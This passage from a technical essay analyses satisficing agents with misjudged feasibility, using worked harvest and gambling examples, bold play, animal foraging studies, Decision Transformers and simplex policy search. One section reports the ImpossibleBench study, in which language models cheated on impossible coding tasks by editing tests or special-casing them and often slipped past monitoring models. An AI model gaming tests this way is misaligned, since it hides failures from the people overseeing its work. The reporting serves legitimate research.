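Suppose the harvest agent expects a yield of x instead of 2x/3, so it starts with an interval of [0, 18] instead of [0, 12]. We can follow the effects of this overestimate round by round. The agent misjudges all efforts by the same factor and its interval is wrong only at the top, so this is not maximization bias. We use this example because the consequences of an inflated top are easiest to see without noise.

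An agent with k rounds left and an aspiration of E that spreads the work evenly makes an effort of E/k in the current round, up to the maximum of 3. The table shows two such agents under the subtraction update, with initial aspirations of 9 and 15.

| Round | Estimated maximum | True maximum | Aspiration (from 9) | Effort | Aspiration (from 15) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 9.00 | 1.50 | 15.00 | 2.50 |
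| 2 | 15 | 10 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 13.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 6.93 | 1.73 | 11.56 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 5.78 | 1.93 | 9.63 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4.49 | 2.25 | 7.63 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.63 | 3.00 |

The agent that aims for 9 finishes with 8.0. It starts too low, at 1.5 instead of 2.25, and by the last round it has doubled its effort and almost reached the maximum.

The rise accelerates because the agent has fewer and fewer rounds over which to spread each shortfall. A round with effort x falls short by x/3. The agent divides this among the k − 1 rounds that remain, so its effort grows by the factor

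1 + 1/(3(k − 1)).

The increase is about 7% after the first round and 33% before the last. The agent makes the same proportional mistake in every round because it never revises the yield it expects.

The target of 9 becomes unreachable in the fourth round. At the start of that round, the agent needs 5.78 and could still harvest 6, so an effort of 2.89 in each remaining round would be enough. It chooses 1.93 instead, after which it needs 4.49 but can harvest at most 4. Because it estimates the maximum at 6, the remaining aspiration still looks easy to meet. Even in the last round, the aspiration lies just inside the estimated interval. The agent discovers the shortfall of about 1 only when the episode is over.

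A longer task would give the agent more time to compensate, but it would not prevent the late rise in effort. With twelve rounds and an aspiration of 18, the first effort is again 1.5. Effort reaches 2.86 in the eleventh round, and in the twelfth the agent would need 3.81, which is more than it can do. It ends with 16.2, about 10% short of its aspiration, compared with 11% in the six-round task.

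The aspiration of 15 is impossible from the start, since the true maximum is 12, but the agent accepts it because its estimated interval extends to 18. After three rounds it still needs 9.63, more than the 9 it believes it can get, so its aspiration leaves the estimated interval for the first time. From then on it works at full effort, and it finishes with 11.4. It would do the same whether or not it clipped the aspiration to 9, because both targets require full effort.

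Under the rescaling update, the same overestimate does not lead the agent to raise its effort. Subtraction deducts the yield the agent received, 2x/3, while rescaling in effect deducts the yield it expected, x. An agent that rescales therefore believes it is exactly on schedule and keeps its effort constant.

| Initial aspiration | Update | First effort | Last effort | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
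| 9 | subtraction | 1.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 | rescaling | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 15 | subtraction | 2.5 | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| 15 | rescaling | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 |

So the update rule determines whether the error leads mostly to a missed target, as under rescaling, or mostly to extreme behaviour toward the end, as under subtraction. Blending the two updates has an intermediate effect. If the agent deducts the average of the expected and the received yield, an aspiration of 9 leads to a final effort of 2.15 and a return of 6.9.

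Which outcome is worse depends on the task. If the effort is the hours a machine runs per day, a busy last day may do no harm, and a return of 8 is much better than 6. If it is the daily dose of a drug, a patient whose dose doubles during the treatment may be worse off than one who gets too little throughout. Designers often choose a target over maximization to avoid extreme actions, and in these cases subtraction can reintroduce them. An agent that compared its first yield with its prediction could correct the error at once by relearning the yield, whichever update it used.

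### When the extremes come

So far, the harvest agent has spread its work evenly. The basic algorithm does not specify how to distribute the work, and the rule the agent uses to do so determines when it works hardest.

Heitzig describes an agent that has seven days to come home with fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six. Its estimates are correct, and it could meet the target by harvesting two apples a day. To keep the agent from taking extreme actions, Heitzig considers two scores that measure how extreme an action is, and has the agent choose the action with the lowest score.

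The first score measures how far the remaining aspiration lies from the middle of the action's feasible interval, on the theory that an agent near the middle keeps its options open. If the agent harvests a apples on the first day, the other six days can change the total by anything from −36 to 36, so the action's interval is [a − 36, a + 36] and its middle is a. The aspiration is 14 and the agent can harvest at most six apples a day, so it harvests six to bring the middle as close to 14 as possible. The next day it still needs eight and harvests six again. On the third day it harvests the last two, then rests for the remainder of the week.

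The second score measures the action itself, by how far the day's harvest is from zero. The agent now does nothing for as long as it can. After four idle days it has three days left, in which it could harvest eighteen apples. If it also rested on the fifth day, it could harvest only twelve, so it harvests two apples that day and six on each of the last two.

| Score | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
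|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the aspiration from the middle | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance of the harvest from zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Both agents collect exactly fourteen apples, and both take the most extreme action available on two days. Adding the scores together only partly fixes this, since the agent still harvests six apples on the first day, then four, two and one. Heitzig explains that each score evaluates a single step and doesn't account for what the agent will have to do later. The sequence therefore recommends using such scores only as a soft preference, so that the agent still chooses partly at random, and looking for measures that take later actions into account.

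When the agent's estimates are correct, the timing affects only when it acts in an extreme way, but if it overestimates its reach, the timing also affects how much it collects. Suppose the harvest agent has an aspiration of 9 and puts off work for as long as it believes it can still reach that total. It rests for the first three rounds because it expects to collect 3 per round in the last three. It then works at full effort but gets only 2 per round, so it ends with 6 instead of 9.

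An agent with correct estimates could follow the same rule safely. It would rest for one round, make an effort of 1.5 in the second and work at full effort in the last four, for a total of exactly 9. The overestimate makes the agent start two rounds too late, when it can harvest at most 6.

We can compare this with an agent that does as much as possible as early as possible. In each round it makes whatever effort it believes will finish the job, up to the maximum of 3.

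| When the agent works | Efforts under subtraction | Return | Efforts under rescaling | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As early as possible | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0.33 | 8.9 | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Evenly | 1.5, 1.6, 1.73, 1.93, 2.25, 3.00 | 8.0 | 1.5 in every round | 6 |
| As late as possible | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 | 6 |

Under rescaling, the timing makes no difference to the return. The agent stops once the yields it expected add up to 9, which always takes a total effort of 9 and brings in 6. Under subtraction, an early start is an advantage because the agent detects the shortfall while it still has rounds left to make it up. It misses its target by only about 0.1, but this requires four rounds at full effort.

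If the agent delays, subtraction loses its advantage. After its first working round, the agent knows that it has received 2 and still needs 7, but it is already working as hard as it can, so the information doesn't change what it does. A delaying agent with inflated estimates therefore has both the large shortfall of rescaling and the extreme effort of subtraction.

A designer who tests these agents only with correct estimates will not see this difference in their returns, because all three ways of timing the work bring in exactly 9 under either update when the agent's estimate matches the true yield.

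## When making up a shortfall means gambling or cheating

The harvest agent can make up a shortfall only by working harder, but other tasks offer more ways to catch up. An agent that trades shares can place a large bet, and an agent that writes software can tamper with the tests that check its work. Depending on how its designer defined the target, an agent that has fallen behind may turn to risky actions, as people who are losing at cards often raise their stakes.

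### A sure 2 or a chance of 4

Suppose the harvest agent needs 8 and has three rounds left. Full effort yields 2 per round, but the agent expects 3, so it believes it can collect 9. It works at full effort for two rounds and gets 4. With one round left it still needs 4, which is more than the 3 it believes it can harvest. Now suppose the task also lets the agent gamble instead of working. The gamble yields 4 with 40% probability and nothing otherwise.

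Work would bring in 2, and the gamble 1.6 on average. An agent with an aspiration for its expected return works, because 2 is closer to 4, and finishes with a total of 6. If it knew the true yield and the gamble had a 60% chance of success, it would gamble, but only because the average would then be 2.4. It does not seek variance, so a sure 2.4 would suit it equally well. A satisficer in the sense used so far would behave the same way, since its goal also concerns the expected return.

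The designer could instead score the agent on the probability that its total reaches 8. With this threshold goal, work cannot succeed and the gamble has a 40% chance, so the agent gambles. It finishes with either 8 or 4, and averages 5.6. If it needed only 2 in the last round, it would choose work, which would be certain to succeed. So an agent with a threshold goal can be cautious or reckless depending on how much it still needs.

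The overestimated yield makes this agent gamble too late. If it had known the true yield, it would have gambled in the first round, because work alone brings in only 6. After a win, it could have collected the remaining 4 in two rounds of work. After a loss, it could still have reached 8 by winning both remaining gambles, which has a probability of 16%. Its overall chance would have been 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 49.6% instead of 40%.

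### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that the best strategy for reaching a threshold can be extreme. In their problem, described in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018), a gambler wants to reach a fixed fortune and may stake any amount up to what they own. Each bet wins an amount equal to the stake with probability w, and otherwise loses the stake. If w is below 1/2, the gambler is most likely to succeed with "bold play", which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

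Suppose the gambler has 2 euros, needs 8, and has a 40% chance of winning each bet. Under bold play they stake 2 euros and then 4, and their chance of success is 40% × 40% = 16%. If they stake one euro at a time, their chance is about 5%.

Large stakes are better here because every euro staked loses 0.2 euros on average. The gambler ends with either 8 euros or nothing, so

8 × probability of success = 2 − 0.2 × expected total stake.

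To maximize the probability of success, the gambler must therefore stake as little as possible on average over the whole game. Bold play takes an expected total stake of 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6 euros, while single-euro bets add up to about 8 euros on average. An agent that wanted an expected fortune of 8 euros would keep its 2 euros, since every bet lowers its expected fortune.

Bold play is no longer best if the game favours the gambler, who should then stake 1 each time if stakes must be whole numbers. Bold play can also fail if the odds depend on the gambler's fortune or if the casino limits the stakes. Suppose the goal is 100 euros, the limit is 30, and the gambler has 49. If they stake 30 and lose, they have 19 left, which three wins turn into 38, 68 and 98. If they stake 29 and lose, they have 20 left, which three wins turn into 40, 70 and exactly 100. The smaller stake is better when wins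 are rare enough. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal, there is some fortune at which a smaller stake beats bold play, however close w is to 1/2.

These results assume that the gambler has unlimited time. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) considers a gambler with a deadline, which is closer to an agent's situation in an episode that ends. In one of its examples, the gambler has 100 dollars, wants 200, and has a 60% chance of winning each bet. Staking everything at once succeeds 60% of the time. Staking one dollar at a time succeeds almost certainly, but takes about 500 bets on average. If there is time for only one bet, the gambler has to stake everything, even though the game is in their favour.

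An agent that overestimates its reach can end up in this position because it notices its shortfall so late.

### Hungry animals

Biologists have proposed a similar rule for animals looking for food. A small bird that needs a certain amount of energy to survive the night may have to choose between a steady food source and a variable one with the same average. According to the energy-budget rule, it should choose the steady source if the average is enough to survive on and the variable source if it isn't.

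The rule follows from a simple calculation if the day's intake is normally distributed and only survival matters. Suppose both sources bring 10 units on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 4.

| Units needed to survive | Chance with the steady source | Chance with the variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 12 | 2.3% | 30.9% |

An animal that cared only about its average intake would be indifferent between the two sources in both rows.

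*Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts the first experiment, in which Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, a species of bird, one feeder that always held the same number of seeds and another that varied around the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the steady feeder, and those short of energy preferred the variable one. Stephens then formalized the rule. More recently, Lim and colleagues argued that an animal should become indifferent again when its energy budget is very low or very high, so the rule isn't a simple switch. In the example above, a bird that needs 30 units has practically no chance with either source.

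In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) tested the rule on 46 wild-caught lizards. The lizards learned to associate one colour of dish with two mealworms and another colour with either none or four, with equal probability. Each lizard then had 28 chances to choose between the dishes. One group had two trials every day, while the other had two trials every third day and no food in between. The lizards that were fed daily chose the steady dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. For the starved lizards, the averages were 7.5 and 10. Both groups ate about the same number of mealworms.

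These lizards changed their preference in the direction the rule predicts, but only moderately. Each group chose its favoured dish about 57% of the time, whereas an agent that maximized its probability of survival would nearly always choose the same dish. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets, so we don't know whether the steady dish would have been too little for the starved group.

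Other experiments contradict the rule. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice pressed a safe and a risky lever equally often for a sugar solution, but mice deprived of food or water preferred the safe one. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time at risky food patches than at steady ones when the patches were close together. When the rats had to travel further, and so could collect less food overall, they shifted toward risk, but only until they spent equal time at both. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* concludes that an extensive literature gives the rule only weak support.

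*Keep your budget together!* by Diederich and colleagues also provides some evidence from people. In the experiment, participants played several rounds of a game to collect a preset number of points, and chose a risky option over a sure one more often when they needed more points.

The energy-budget rule is therefore a better guide to what an agent with a threshold goal should do than to what animals do. This makes it more relevant to artificial agents, because a designer can program a threshold goal exactly and the agent may pursue it more consistently than a lizard would.

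### Actions the agent hardly knows

An agent with a goal for its expected return has no reason to seek variance, but it may still be drawn to actions it knows little about. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a simple agent of this kind. It repeatedly chooses among several actions, each of which pays 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and otherwise 0. It looks for an action whose average reward is at least S, its aspiration. It gives each action the value

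(share of all trials spent on the action) × (average reward so far − S)

and always takes the action with the highest value.

If some action meets the aspiration, this rule favours actions the agent has tried often. If every action falls short, all the values are negative, and the rule favours actions the agent has rarely tried, because a small share of trials brings a value closer to zero. For example, suppose S is 0.9 and the agent has tried action A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.3. Their values are 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.24 and 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12, so the agent chooses B, even though its average reward is half of A's.

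The agent goes back to A once it has tried B more often, but it never settles on either option. If the averages stay the same, the two values are equal when the agent chooses A in two thirds of trials and B in one third. The agent then earns 0.5 per trial, compared with 0.6 if it always chose A. If S were 0.5, A would meet the aspiration and the agent would stay with it.

Shinriki and colleagues rewrite the rule to show where this behaviour comes from. Adding S to every value does not change which action has the highest value, and it turns the value into an estimate of the reward:

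(1 − share) × S + share × average reward so far.

In effect, the agent assumes that an unfamiliar action will return exactly what the agent needs, and it relies less on this assumption only as the action's share of trials grows. In the example, it estimates 0.78 for B and 0.66 for A.

In a simulation with eight actions, each action had a randomly drawn chance of giving a reward. When the target S was set to 1, which no action was likely to reach, the agent's loss compared with always choosing the best action grew steadily throughout. Lowering S in response to the observed rewards reduced this loss. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) had already extended the original rule to neural networks. In that version, an action counts as unfamiliar if the agent has rarely tried it in similar situations.

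Shinriki and colleagues note the resemblance to the energy-budget rule, but their agent favours actions it has tried few times rather than actions with high variance. It would value a steady and a variable action equally if it had tried both equally often and received the same average reward from each.

#### Noise can have the same effect

Ordinary estimation error can lead the agent to choose unfamiliar actions, even without a rule that favours them. Suppose an action is truly worth 1, but the agent's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the action looks worth 2 or more is 16%. With ten such actions and independent errors, the chance that at least one looks that good is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

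Suppose the agent also has a familiar action that it correctly values at 1.5. With an aspiration of 1.5, it can take this action. With an inflated aspiration of 2, the familiar action falls short, but in 82% of cases some unfamiliar action seems good enough. If the agent takes that action, it gets 1 on average, less than the familiar action would have given it. The inflated aspiration pushes the agent toward the actions whose values it knows least well.

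The attraction weakens as the agent gains experience. The figures in the table are for individual rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and an agent that estimates each action's value by its average reward.

| Trials of each action | Standard deviation of the error | One action looks worth 2 or more | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

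An agent with no preference for variance can still end up gambling, because it needs more trials to estimate more variable rewards equally well. If an action's rewards have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the standard error after four trials is 2 instead of 0.5, and the chance that the action looks worth 2 or more rises from 2.3% to 31%. An observer would see the agent choose high-variance actions when it falls behind and might conclude that it has a threshold goal.

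Unfamiliar actions aren't always overrated by this much. If their true values also vary around 1, with a standard deviation of 1, then an action that looks worth 2 is really worth 1.5 on average. The agent can learn from the outcome, so in a repeated task it will soon stop choosing an action that returns less than expected. The danger is greatest in tasks that occur only once, and for agents that stop learning before they are deployed.

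### Asking for a lucky return

Some agents gamble because they learned from records that include lucky outcomes. A Decision Transformer is a neural network trained on records of past episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. The user enters the return they want, and the network produces the action that usually preceded that return in the records.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this method fails when returns depend on chance. In their simplest task, the agent chooses among three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The records come from an agent that chose actions at random.

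If someone asks the trained policy for a return of 1, it imitates the episodes that ended with 1. Two thirds of these episodes used the safe action and one third used the gamble, so the policy gambles a third of the time. Its expected return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data cannot correct this. The policy has accurately learned the proportions in the records, but the selected episodes include only the gambles that won. If someone asked for a return that only a losing gamble had ever produced, the policy would take that gamble every time.

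The trained policy misjudges feasibility by treating every return that has followed an action as one the action can reliably produce. This mistake does not come from having a threshold goal. An agent that maximized its probability of getting 1 would always take the safe action, which is certain to succeed, while the trained policy succeeds only five times in six.

Paster and colleagues proved that such a policy can reliably deliver a return that occurs in its records only if selecting the episodes with that return leaves the probabilities of events in the environment unchanged. The gambling task fails this condition because the gamble has a 50% chance of success but succeeds in 100% of the selected episodes. The theorem gives no guarantee for returns that never occur in the records, and the network has to extrapolate to them.

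They compared three methods in this task and in two games. Even with the requested return that worked best, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 in the gambling task, where 1 was possible. It reached 0.57 in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where an agent scored 1 for creating a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. Increasing its data from 5% of the records to the full 5 million steps did not improve the 2048 score. Conservative Q-Learning, which learns cautious value estimates from the same records, reached 1.0 in the gambling task and 0.7 in 2048.

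The third method, ESPER, was the paper's own. It sorts past episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the policy on these labels. In the gambling task, the episodes with the gamble that loses on average would form one group, and each would be labelled −2.5 whether or not its gamble paid off. A request for a return of 1 would then lead only to the safe action. ESPER reached 1.0 in the gambling task and 0.81 in 2048, and its actual returns were much closer to the requested ones.

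The second game was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block one column. The records included a player that always used this column and could win by luck. ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the paper gives the Decision Transformer's best score as 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to its settings.

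ESPER replaces the returns that happened to occur with estimates of expected returns. This correction matters especially for target-seeking agents, because a feasible set should contain expected returns.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A threshold goal can explain why an agent gambles, but an agent with a goal for its expected return may also cheat. Suppose the harvest agent needs 4 in its last round and can record a false harvest of 4. If its return is whatever the record shows, working and gambling both fall short of its aspiration, while the false entry meets it exactly.

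If the agent had needed only 2, work would also have met the aspiration, and a preference for actions with few side effects could have led the agent to choose it. Such a preference cannot help when an inflated aspiration rules out the honest actions. The target looks unreachable to the designer, but the agent can reach it in a way the designer did not intend.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested how language models behave in such cases by giving them programming tasks that they could not solve honestly. Each task had a description of what the program should do and a set of tests to check it. Zhong and colleagues made the tests contradict the description, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong.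 A model that passed all the tests must therefore have cheated.

The impossible tasks were of two types, those with one altered test result and those with contradictory tests. Each type included 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the repair tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered result. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote programs that gave special answers when they detected a test.

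The rate depended heavily on the instructions and on what other options the model had. The table shows three comparisons for GPT-5, all on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Type of task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | Repairs | 54% | 9% |

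The option to ask for help also reduced the rate for another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Without this option, the models had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback after failed attempts. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all models on the repair tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed. We would expect such an increase if a shortfall leads to cheating, but it is small, and most of the cheating occurred even with a single submission.

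However, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they cheated mainly because they were struggling. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model may need to understand a lot of code even to cheat on a hard repair. So the cheating rate depends partly on how well a model can cheat, as well as on how far it is from an honest solution.

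Cheating also hides the shortfall, because the tests pass. Zhong and colleagues used two language models to check the transcripts for cheating. These models caught 86–89% of the cases in the puzzles but only 42–65% in the repairs. In some of the missed cases, the cheating model had justified the wrong behaviour as necessary for compatibility with older software.

These experiments do not show that misjudged feasibility causes cheating. The researchers made the targets unreachable and did not measure what each model believed it could achieve. A model that cheats may have overestimated its chance of an honest solution and switched to cheating late, or it may have recognized the contradiction at once and treated passing the tests as the real goal. The effect of the option to ask for help suggests that GPT-5 could often recognize the problem, but the option may also have prompted it to look for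 one. The work on Decision Transformers has the same limitation, because these models do not produce a separate estimate of what they can reach.

A more direct test would keep the task the same and change only the agent's estimates. Researchers could give all agents a target slightly higher than they can reach through honest work. They would tell one group the true yield of its actions and the other an inflated yield. In every round, they would ask each agent how much it expected to achieve, and they would record when it first gambled or cheated. They could repeat the experiment with a target just within reach of honest work, where only the misinformed agents should fall behind.

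## Underestimated reach: refused targets, lost slack and needless randomness

An agent that underestimates its reach turns down targets it could have met. The other effects depend on why the estimate is too narrow. Some agents know exactly what a few policies return but ignore all others. They still meet every target they accept, but they have fewer ways to do so and may have to randomize more. Agents whose learned values are too low can also miss targets they accept, usually by collecting too much.

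### Leaving policies out

The agent in the earlier example can buy zero or one apple on each of two days. With its full intervals, [0, 2] at the start and [0, 1] on the second day, it always meets an aspiration of 1 exactly.

Now suppose the only second-day policy the agent considers is to toss a fair coin and buy an apple on heads. It correctly values this policy at 0.5. Buying nothing on the first day then gives an expected total of 0.5, and buying an apple gives 1.5, so the agent estimates the interval for the whole task at [0.5, 1.5]. These sets satisfy conditions A to C, so the agent meets any aspiration in this interval on average. But to meet an aspiration of 1, it has to choose each first-day action with probability 0.5 and then toss the coin on the second day.

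| Apples bought | Probability with full intervals | Probability with the coin-tossing policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The agent also refuses an aspiration of 2, although it could meet it by buying an apple on both days.

The loss grows with the length of the task. With ten days and a coin toss on every day after the first, the estimated interval is [4.5, 5.5], while the true one is [0, 10]. An agent with an aspiration of 5 averages five apples, but it buys exactly five in only 25% of episodes and misses by at least two in 34%. Even after buying an apple on each of the first five days, it keeps tossing the coin because it knows of no other policy.

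The harvest task shows how the agent loses slack. Suppose the agent knows the true yield but builds its intervals from only two policies, no effort and a constant effort of 2.25. Its first interval is [0, 9], so it accepts an aspiration of 9. With the full interval, it could choose any effort from 0 to 3 in the first round. With the narrower one, it believes it can collect at most 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 in the other five rounds, so it needs 1.5 now, which takes an effort of at least 2.25. This leaves it only a quarter of the full range in the first round, and it could not choose a low effort even if that were safer.

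A designer may still prefer narrow intervals as safety bounds, because an agent that clips its aspiration to the top of such an interval settles at an effort of 2.25 instead of full effort.

### How much a simplex leaves out

With one metric, the designer can avoid this loss by using the maximizing and minimizing policies, whose returns span the whole interval. With several metrics, a reference simplex usually leaves out some achievable returns, because it has only d + 1 corners and the true feasible set may have many more.

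How much the simplex leaves out depends on the shape of the feasible set. The agent that divides one hour between different kinds of fruit has a feasible set that is itself a simplex, so nothing is left out. If it has a separate hour for each kind, its feasible set is a square for two kinds and a cube for three. The largest triangle in a square covers half of it. The largest tetrahedron in a cube joins four corners, no two of which share an edge. It leaves out four pieces, each with a sixth of the cube's volume, so it covers one third.

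A polytope with very many corners can resemble a ball, and there the loss is greater. The largest simplex in a ball is a regular one, with all edges equal and every corner on the surface. Call its volume S(d) for a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The centre of the ball lies at a distance of 1/d from each face of the simplex, so the height of the simplex is 1 + 1/d. Each face is a regular simplex with one dimension fewer, inside a ball of radius √(1 − 1/d²). The volume is the area of the base times the height, divided by d:

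S(d) = (1/d) × (1 + 1/d) × (1 − 1/d²)^((d−1)/2) × S(d − 1)

In one dimension the simplex is the interval from −1 to 1, so S(1) = 2. The table compares the results with the volume of the ball.

| Number of metrics | Volume of the largest simplex | Volume of the ball | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.14 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.513 | 4.19 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.146 | 4.93 | 3% |
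| 5 | 0.032 | 5.26 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.00012 | 4.06 | 0.003% |

If the feasible set were a ball and people chose targets evenly from across it, an agent with five metrics and a fixed simplex would therefore refuse more than 99% of the targets it could meet.

### Choosing the simplex to fit the target

The simplex need not be fixed. Dima and colleagues choose the reference policies after they know the target, so that the simplex encloses it. How much of the feasible set the simplex covers then matters much less, because the agent only has to reach that one target.

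Their search starts from a point x that lies in both the aspiration and the feasible set, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a direction at random in the space of metrics.
2. Build a policy by working backwards from the end of the episode. In each state, choose the action whose expected return lies as nearly as possible in the chosen direction from x. For a state halfway through the episode, use half of x, on the assumption that the agent has already collected the other half.
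3. Once there are at least d + 1 policies, check whether x is a mixture of their expected returns. If it is, keep d + 1 policies that suffice for the mixture and stop.
4. Otherwise, take the direction from each policy's return toward x, average these directions, and repeat from step 2 with the average.

With two metrics, we can picture x as a point on a map. Suppose the first policy's return lies due north of x. The search then aims south, but the policy it finds has a return south-east of x. The directions from these two returns back to x are south and north-west, which average to west-southwest. If the third policy's return lies roughly in that direction from x, the three returns form a triangle around x.

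Dima and colleagues compare the search with a random baseline, in which every policy's return lies in a random direction from x. The baseline needs exactly 2d + 1 tries on average, or five with two metrics. In the two-metric case, three random directions surround x a quarter of the time. The chance that k directions have not yet surrounded it is k/2^(k−1), which falls to 2% after ten tries.

The search needed fewer tries than this in their simulations, but the targets were probably easy ones. Each simulated episode had ten steps, and each step added a random amount between 0 and 1 to every metric. The target was 5 in every metric, which is what an agent would collect on average by acting at random, so there should be policies on all sides of it. When a target is near the edge of the feasible set, nearly all policies lie on one side of it, and the search may take much longer. Changing units,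 for example from euros to cents, can also change which policies the search finds, because it compares angles.

#### When the target is out of reach

The search assumes that x is feasible. If it isn't, no collection of policies can surround it, so the check in step 3 always fails and the search never ends. Dima and colleagues give no rule for stopping in this case.

In the earlier example, an agent wants four apples and four oranges but can pick only one piece of fruit in each of six rounds. No policy returns more than six pieces, so no mixture of policies can reach eight. The search would keep adding policies that fall short of the target. The designer could limit the number of tries, but a failed search would not prove that the target is unreachable, because the search could also fail on a feasible target near the edge of the return set. With such a limit, the agent would refuse ambitious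 targets more often than modest ones, even when both were feasible.

The weighted sums used for outer approximations can settle the question. Here, equal weights for apples and oranges are enough. For every infeasible point, some set of weights proves that the point is infeasible, though the agent may have to try several before finding one that does.

#### What the agent still loses

Even a simplex that encloses the target leaves the agent with less slack. In each state, Dima and colleagues' agent first picks one candidate action freely from all those available, and a designer can apply safety criteria to this choice. It then picks one balancing action for each corner of the simplex and gives the free choice the highest probability that keeps the average result within the aspiration.

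The agent can take its freely chosen action with certainty if the aspiration fits inside that action's simplex. Otherwise, it has to mix in balancing actions. A narrow simplex makes mixing more likely, so it can add randomness and reduce the influence of the safety criteria.

The agent may also lose some of the latitude its instructions gave it. Suppose someone asks the harvest agent for a return between 8 and 10. An effort of at most 2.25 gives it the interval [0, 9], so it can use only the part of the request from 8 to 9. Later in the episode, Dima and colleagues' agent moves a copy of its aspiration into the next state's simplex and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. Since the aspiration never grows back, shrinking it early leaves the agent less freedom in every later step.

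Some shrinking is deliberate, because a smaller aspiration makes it easier to balance the action the agent freely chooses now. Dima and colleagues suggest removing an equal share of the original volume at each step. In a ten-step episode, the aspiration keeps at most 70% of its volume after three steps and ends as a single point. A narrow simplex shrinks the aspiration faster than this schedule, which leaves the agent less freedom in choosing later actions.

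### When the learned values are too low

All the agents so far in this section had exact estimates of what their reference policies would return, but an agent that undervalues its own actions may lack them.

The earlier harvest agent expects a yield of x/3, half the true yield. Its first estimated interval is [0, 6], so it refuses an aspiration of 9. If it clips the target instead, it may behave like a maximizer. It accepts an aspiration of 4 and starts with an effort of 3 × 4/6 = 2.

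| Round | Effort under rescaling | Total so far | Effort under subtraction | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.67 | 1.6 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.2 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5.33 | 0.8 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.67 | 0.4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 8.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Under rescaling, the agent has met its target after three rounds but carries on as before, because it deducts only the yield it expected. It finishes with 8, twice its aspiration.

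Under subtraction, the agent notices each surplus and reduces its effort, so it reaches exactly 4. This correction succeeds because the agent can always work less, whereas when it overestimated its yields, it ended with extreme effort and still fell short. It still distributes its work badly, because it starts with an effort of 2 and is idle at the end, while an agent with the correct yield would make an effort of 1 in every round.

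Subtraction can fail if the agent cannot stop collecting. Suppose the aspiration is 5 and the machine always runs at an effort of at least 1, so the true interval is [4, 12]. An agent with the correct yield would choose 1.25 in every round. The agent that expects x/3 chooses 2.5, 2 and 1.5 in the first three rounds, then runs at the minimum for the rest of the episode. By the fifth round, it needs only another 0.33 but has to collect at least 1.33 before the episode ends, so it finishes with 6.

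### The aspiration-based Q-learning experiments

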